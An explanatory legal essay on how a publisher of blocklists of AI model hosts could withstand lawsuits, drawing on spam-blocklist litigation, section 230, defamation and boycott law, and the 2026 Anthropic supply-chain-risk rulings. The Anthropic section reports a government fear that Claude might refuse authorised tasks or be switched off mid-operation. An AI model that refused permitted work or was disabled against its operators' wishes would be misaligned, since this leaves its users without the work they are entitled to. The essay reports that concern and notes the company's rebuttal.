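In August 2000 the polling company Harris Interactive sued MAPS, which ran the Realtime Blackhole List, and asked for an emergency order to get off the list. Courts usually grant such an order only if the company suing seems likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair later. The judge refused within a week (Schonwald 2000, *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case*). That July, the marketing company yesmail had obtained a temporary order against MAPS before the two sides settled.

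In January 2001 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order MAPS to remove the addresses of Media3, a web host, from its blocklist. Some of Media3's customers sold bulk email software, and MAPS had called the host "spam-friendly". The court doubted that this was defamatory, since the label appeared to be accurate (McCullagh 2001, *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List*).

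The Media3 case is the mail case closest to the position of Heron, the hypothetical inference provider, because MAPS objected to what Media3's customers sold. A publisher who wrote that Heron serves two models with their safeguards removed could make the same defence. But the Massachusetts court only denied a preliminary order, so its ruling carries less weight than a judgment after trial.

Two New Zealand internet providers, Xtra and Actrix, obtained court orders requiring Alan Brown to remove them from ORBS, the aggressive relay list he ran from that country, and the list closed in 2001. *ORBZ Demise Resurrects Spam Debate* (Wagner, 2002) describes three projects that started up to replace it.

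ORBZ, one of the replacements, shut down in March 2002 without a court ruling on it. The city of Battle Creek, Michigan, had started a criminal investigation after an ORBZ test message crashed its mail server. A Texas internet provider that had relied on ORBZ told Wagner that within a day it could barely cope with the spam, and it switched to Spamhaus. ORDB, another replacement, tested a server only after somebody complained about it, so the server's owner had less reason to call the test an attack.

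The longest case began in 2006, when the email marketing company e360 Insight sued Spamhaus in Illinois for defamation and for interfering with its existing and future contracts. Spamhaus, which is based in Britain, objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it, then withdrew its defence. Its lawyers left the case in the middle of a hearing, according to CircleID's *Spamhaus Appeal*, and the judge gave e360 a default judgment of $11,715,000. e360 also asked the judge to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended, which would have disrupted the list for its users everywhere, but the judge declined.

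In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default because Spamhaus had given up its objection, but threw out the damages and an order restricting what Spamhaus could list (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007). The lower court then held a trial on damages and awarded $27,002 (Justia, *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project*, 2011). On the second appeal, the appeals court ordered judgment for three dollars, one for each claim (Hamilton, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, 2011).

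e360 lost the money through its own conduct. It delayed so long in producing evidence that it could call only one witness with personal knowledge of its losses, according to Techdirt's *e360's $11 Million Win Against Spamhaus… Now Reduced To Just $3* (2011). At the hearing, another judge, Richard Posner, scolded its lawyer for claiming that a "fly-by-night, nothing company" had lost $130 million, as Balasubramani (2011) recounts in *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*.

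No court examined whether Spamhaus had defamed e360, because the default settled that question in e360's favour. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether blocklists are legal, but it shows that ignoring a foreign lawsuit can be expensive for a publisher.

### How a publisher can win and still close

Suppose Heron sues a volunteer publisher for $1 million. The publisher has a 95% chance of winning, but defending the case through trial would cost $400,000, and in American courts each side usually pays its own lawyers. Keeping Heron on the list therefore has an expected cost of $450,000 (the legal fees plus a 5% chance of losing $1 million), while removing it costs nothing. A publisher with $50,000 in the bank will probably remove Heron, and other hosts will notice that it did.

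If the publisher could get the case dismissed at the start for $40,000, it might keep the entry. Some American states, including California, have laws that let defendants sued over public statements seek early dismissal and recover their legal fees. A federal immunity can also end a case early.

### Does section 230 protect a list of AI hosts?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. It helped SpamCop, a service that forwarded people's spam complaints to internet providers, when the bulk mailer OptInRealBig sued. The judge refused an injunction because SpamCop had not altered the complaints, ClickZ's *OptInRealBig Denied Injunction in Case Against SpamCop* reports. A publisher of AI blocklists could rely on this protection for other people's reports that it passes on, but not for its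 own conclusions.

Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects online services that restrict material in good faith because they consider it obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects those who give others the technical means to restrict such material, and doesn't mention good faith. A California appeals court found a man immune under section 230 after a company sued him over a filter he had built from other people's lists of open relays.

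The leading case on paragraph (B) is *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009). Kaspersky's security software blocked Zango's programs, which showed people advertisements as they browsed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Kaspersky was immune because it supplied a filtering tool. One judge agreed but worried that a company could use the same immunity to block competitors.

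Enigma Software alleged that its rival Malwarebytes flagged Enigma's security programs as potentially unwanted in order to stifle competition. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 immunity doesn't cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 it ruled that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a testable factual claim, so Enigma could sue for false advertising.

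Paragraph (B) might cover a list of AI hosts, depending on the list's form and who uses it. The law protects providers of online services and filtering software. A database that a browser or company firewall queries automatically, as mail servers query a DNSBL, has a good chance of qualifying, but a PDF that names ten bad hosts probably doesn't qualify.

The law also covers only restrictions on access to *material*, such as when a company uses the list to block its employees from Heron's website. A bank that closes Heron's account, or a cloud company that stops renting it processors, is refusing to do business rather than restricting access to material. The immunity may therefore be weakest for the intermediaries whose refusal would hurt Heron most.

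Instructions for a cyberattack aren't obscene or harassing, so the publisher would also have to show that they are "otherwise objectionable". Some courts have read that phrase to cover only material similar to the other kinds the statute lists. In its 2019 Enigma ruling, the Ninth Circuit thought Congress had probably meant the phrase to include unwanted content that nobody could have foreseen in the 1990s. Under that reading, a model that helps people break into computers could well qualify.

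The same ruling would make it risky for a closed developer such as OpenAI or Google to run the list. Because open-weight models compete with closed ones, Heron could argue that the developer had listed it to take Heron's customers.

### What could a listed host still claim?

If the immunity doesn't apply, a **defamation** claim depends mainly on the entry's content. Truth is a complete defence, and so is opinion if it doesn't imply false facts. "Heron's model answered 41 of our 50 test requests" is easy to defend with a recording of the test. "Heron works with criminals" is much riskier, even if some of its customers are criminals, because it implies that Heron knows about them.

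To prove **interference with contract**, Heron would have to show that the publisher deliberately caused a customer or supplier to break a contract, or used improper means to drive it away. Giving someone true information is not normally improper. One of ORDB's staff told Wagner in its defence that "we do not force them" to use the list. That defence is weaker if the publisher phones Heron's bank every week to ask why it hasn't acted.

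A **group boycott** claim, which falls under competition law, is mostly a risk for the enforcers, though a publisher that organised them could face one too. Companies may each decide not to deal with Heron, even if they all read the same list, but they risk liability if they agree with each other not to. American courts condemn some boycotts almost automatically, mainly when powerful companies cut off a competitor from something it needs. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

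A blocklist meant to stop wrongdoing may still be illegal. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and they circulated the names of shops that broke the rule. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was also illegal. AI developers that jointly refused to deal with companies accused of copying their models could face a similar argument, but each could still ban suspicious accounts on its own.

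Recent disputes over advertising lists have reached the courts. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an advertisers' initiative, wrote common standards for the kinds of content that brands might not want to appear beside. In August 2024 X, Elon Musk's social network, sued GARM's parent body and several advertisers, alleging that they had conspired to withhold advertising. The parent body closed GARM within days, saying that the allegations had drained its resources. A federal judge in Texas reportedly dismissed the suit in March 2026.

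In February 2026, NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news websites, sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. The FTC had allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy a large rival in 2025 on condition that it didn't steer clients' advertising according to publishers' political views. NewsGuard argues that the FTC worded the condition to stop Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. Someone who rated AI hosts could face a similar restriction if a government disliked the ratings.

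### Officials who press private companies

Private companies can usually refuse to deal with a host for their own reasons, but a government official who threatens them into refusing may violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US.

The Supreme Court case behind this rule, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), was about a blocklist. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and told them it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book, but distributors stopped selling the listed titles, and the Court held that the commission's actions were unlawful censorship.

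*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) applied the rule to payment companies. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site used by sex workers and traffickers. Both did so within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop because he had used the authority of his office to threaten companies he had no power to regulate. The order didn't require Visa or Mastercard to take Backpage back.

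In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of offering to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would be unconstitutional if true. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not coerce companies into doing so. A lower court later ruled that Vullo didn't have to pay damages because the law had been too unclear at the time.

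Senator Hassan's letter asking Hugging Face about undressing tools looks like persuasion, since a single senator can't fine the company. A bank regulator who told a bank to drop Hugging Face or expect a harder inspection would be coercing the bank. A host that sued would also have to show that the official was targeting speech. Whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech is unsettled, and renting out processors looks even less like speech.

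Official pressure behind a private listing can also be challenged in court. If a regulator threatened a publisher into adding Heron, Heron could sue the regulator even though nobody had issued an order. A publisher can accept evidence from a government agency, but it should check the evidence itself and record why it acted.

### The designation of Anthropic

The closest case of an AI company fighting a government list involves Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In late 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that act without human control.

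On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department formally made the designation on 3 March, under two laws. Challenges to designations under one of those laws must go to an appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

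| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the company need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost everything in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her reasons apply to many kinds of government list.

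Lin held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The department's case was undermined by an email sent on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which the official whose memo had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

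The government conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which Lin called a secondary boycott. The ban still did some damage, because law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with the company. Anthropic estimated that if the measures returned, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. So an official can create something like a blocklist with a social media post, even without the power to enforce it.

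Lin also found the procedure unfair. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the company can't reach, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. Anthropic could have explained this earlier, but it saw the department's reasoning only after it had sued. The memo's author was also the official negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence branch.

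Lin's order draws on *Hesai*, a decision the Washington appeals court issued nine days earlier. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that, except in a genuine emergency, the government must first notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Hesai stayed on the list while the department redid the procedure.

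Hesai had a right to this procedure because the listing both damaged its reputation and disqualified it from some government contracts. Damage to a company's reputation is generally not enough by itself, so a government table that ranked AI hosts without legal consequences might not require a hearing, but one that agencies had to use when buying software probably would.

The Washington court reached the opposite result in Anthropic's case. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered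 authorised, as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without bad intent. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about deceptive and subversive acts. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling treats an openly stated contract term as a security threat.

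In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin's decision in the California case gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The department could have addressed that uncertainty by choosing another supplier, which Lin's order still allows.

The Washington ruling gives reason to doubt that government lists will make AI safer. The department listed Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model, and would have had no such reason to list Heron, which restricts almost nothing.

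On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it agrees, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

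### European law

Section 230 doesn't apply in European courts, and defamation law there can be harder on publishers. In England the publisher has to prove that a damaging factual statement is true, whereas in the United States the claimant usually has to prove that it is false. A company suing in England also has to show serious financial loss, which Heron could probably do if a bank had dropped it. American courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment that falls short of American free-speech protections, but this helps only a publisher whose money is in the United States.

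In 2018, Germany's highest civil court rejected the publisher Axel Springer's claim that the ad blocker Adblock Plus was unfair competition. Adblock Plus hides web advertisements that match a filter list but lets through those that meet its standards, and its maker, Eyeo, charges large companies for that exemption. The court reasoned that each user chose to install the program and that Springer could turn away visitors who used it. The publisher of a list of AI hosts has a similar defence if each company decides for itself whether to adopt the list. However, the case concerned unfair commercial practices, and a blocklist publisher that dominated its market could still face a claim for abusing its position.

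Data protection law matters when a list names people, such as the uploaders of altered models or someone who runs an agent alone. In Britain, the Consulting Association for years kept secret files on more than 3,000 construction workers, many of them union activists, and building companies paid to check job applicants against the files. The workers couldn't correct mistakes because they didn't know the files existed. The data protection regulator seized the files in 2009. A court fined the man who ran the association, and several of the companies later apologised and paid compensation.

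In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score counts as making an automated decision about a person if lenders rely heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. EU law restricts such decisions and lets people contest them, but these protections don't cover companies like Heron. If an AI system scored individual agent operators and marketplaces refused everyone below 50, the publisher of the scores might not be able to defend them as mere opinion.

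### A list that could survive a lawsuit

The precautions Iverson took in running the 1999 relay list would still help today. Anyone who looked up a server could see the evidence against it, and the server's owner could reach Iverson by email or through the website even while the list was blocking the server's mail. Iverson had also explained the project to the company that hosted it, so that angry complaints wouldn't get the list taken offline, and had offers of hosting elsewhere. Other operators were less careful. Jacob cites one list that told people to allow four to six months for a removal, and another that had no published removal process.

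A publisher of AI listings should write entries that describe a test and leave the conclusion to the reader. For Heron, the publisher might write that on 3 November a tester opened an account with only a card number, that two named models answered 41 of 50 requests, and that the tester did not test the other 38 models. The publisher would keep the full answers as evidence for a court.

Before listing Heron, the publisher could send it the evidence and allow ten days for a reply. No law requires a private publisher to do this, but the Anthropic case shows how a basic misunderstanding can persist when nobody asks the company. If Heron removed the models within the ten days, the publisher would achieve its aim without a listing or a lawsuit. In an emergency, such as when a host is helping with an attack in progress, the publisher could list the host first and hear its reply afterwards.

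Testers should use accounts they are allowed to open and stay within ordinary traffic limits. ORBZ got into trouble because of a test rather than a listing. Heron's terms of service may forbid testing, so the publisher should get legal advice first and perhaps ask other customers for their records instead of testing.

The publisher should also keep Heron's competitors and government officials away from individual decisions. Developers could donate money or computing time, but a panel without a stake in the result should decide who goes on the list. Each enforcer should choose for itself whether to use the list and what to do about a match. A contract requiring all members to drop every listed host would make the list more powerful, but it would give Heron written evidence of an agreement to boycott it.

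Finally, the publisher needs money for lawyers before it lists anyone. It could set up a company so that volunteers don't risk their homes, buy insurance that covers defamation, and ask the enforcers who benefit from the list to pay into a defence fund. If 200 companies each paid $2,000 a year, one year's contributions would cover the $400,000 defence in the earlier example. Heron would then have less reason to sue just to frighten the publisher, and the publisher could afford to keep an entry it knew was right.
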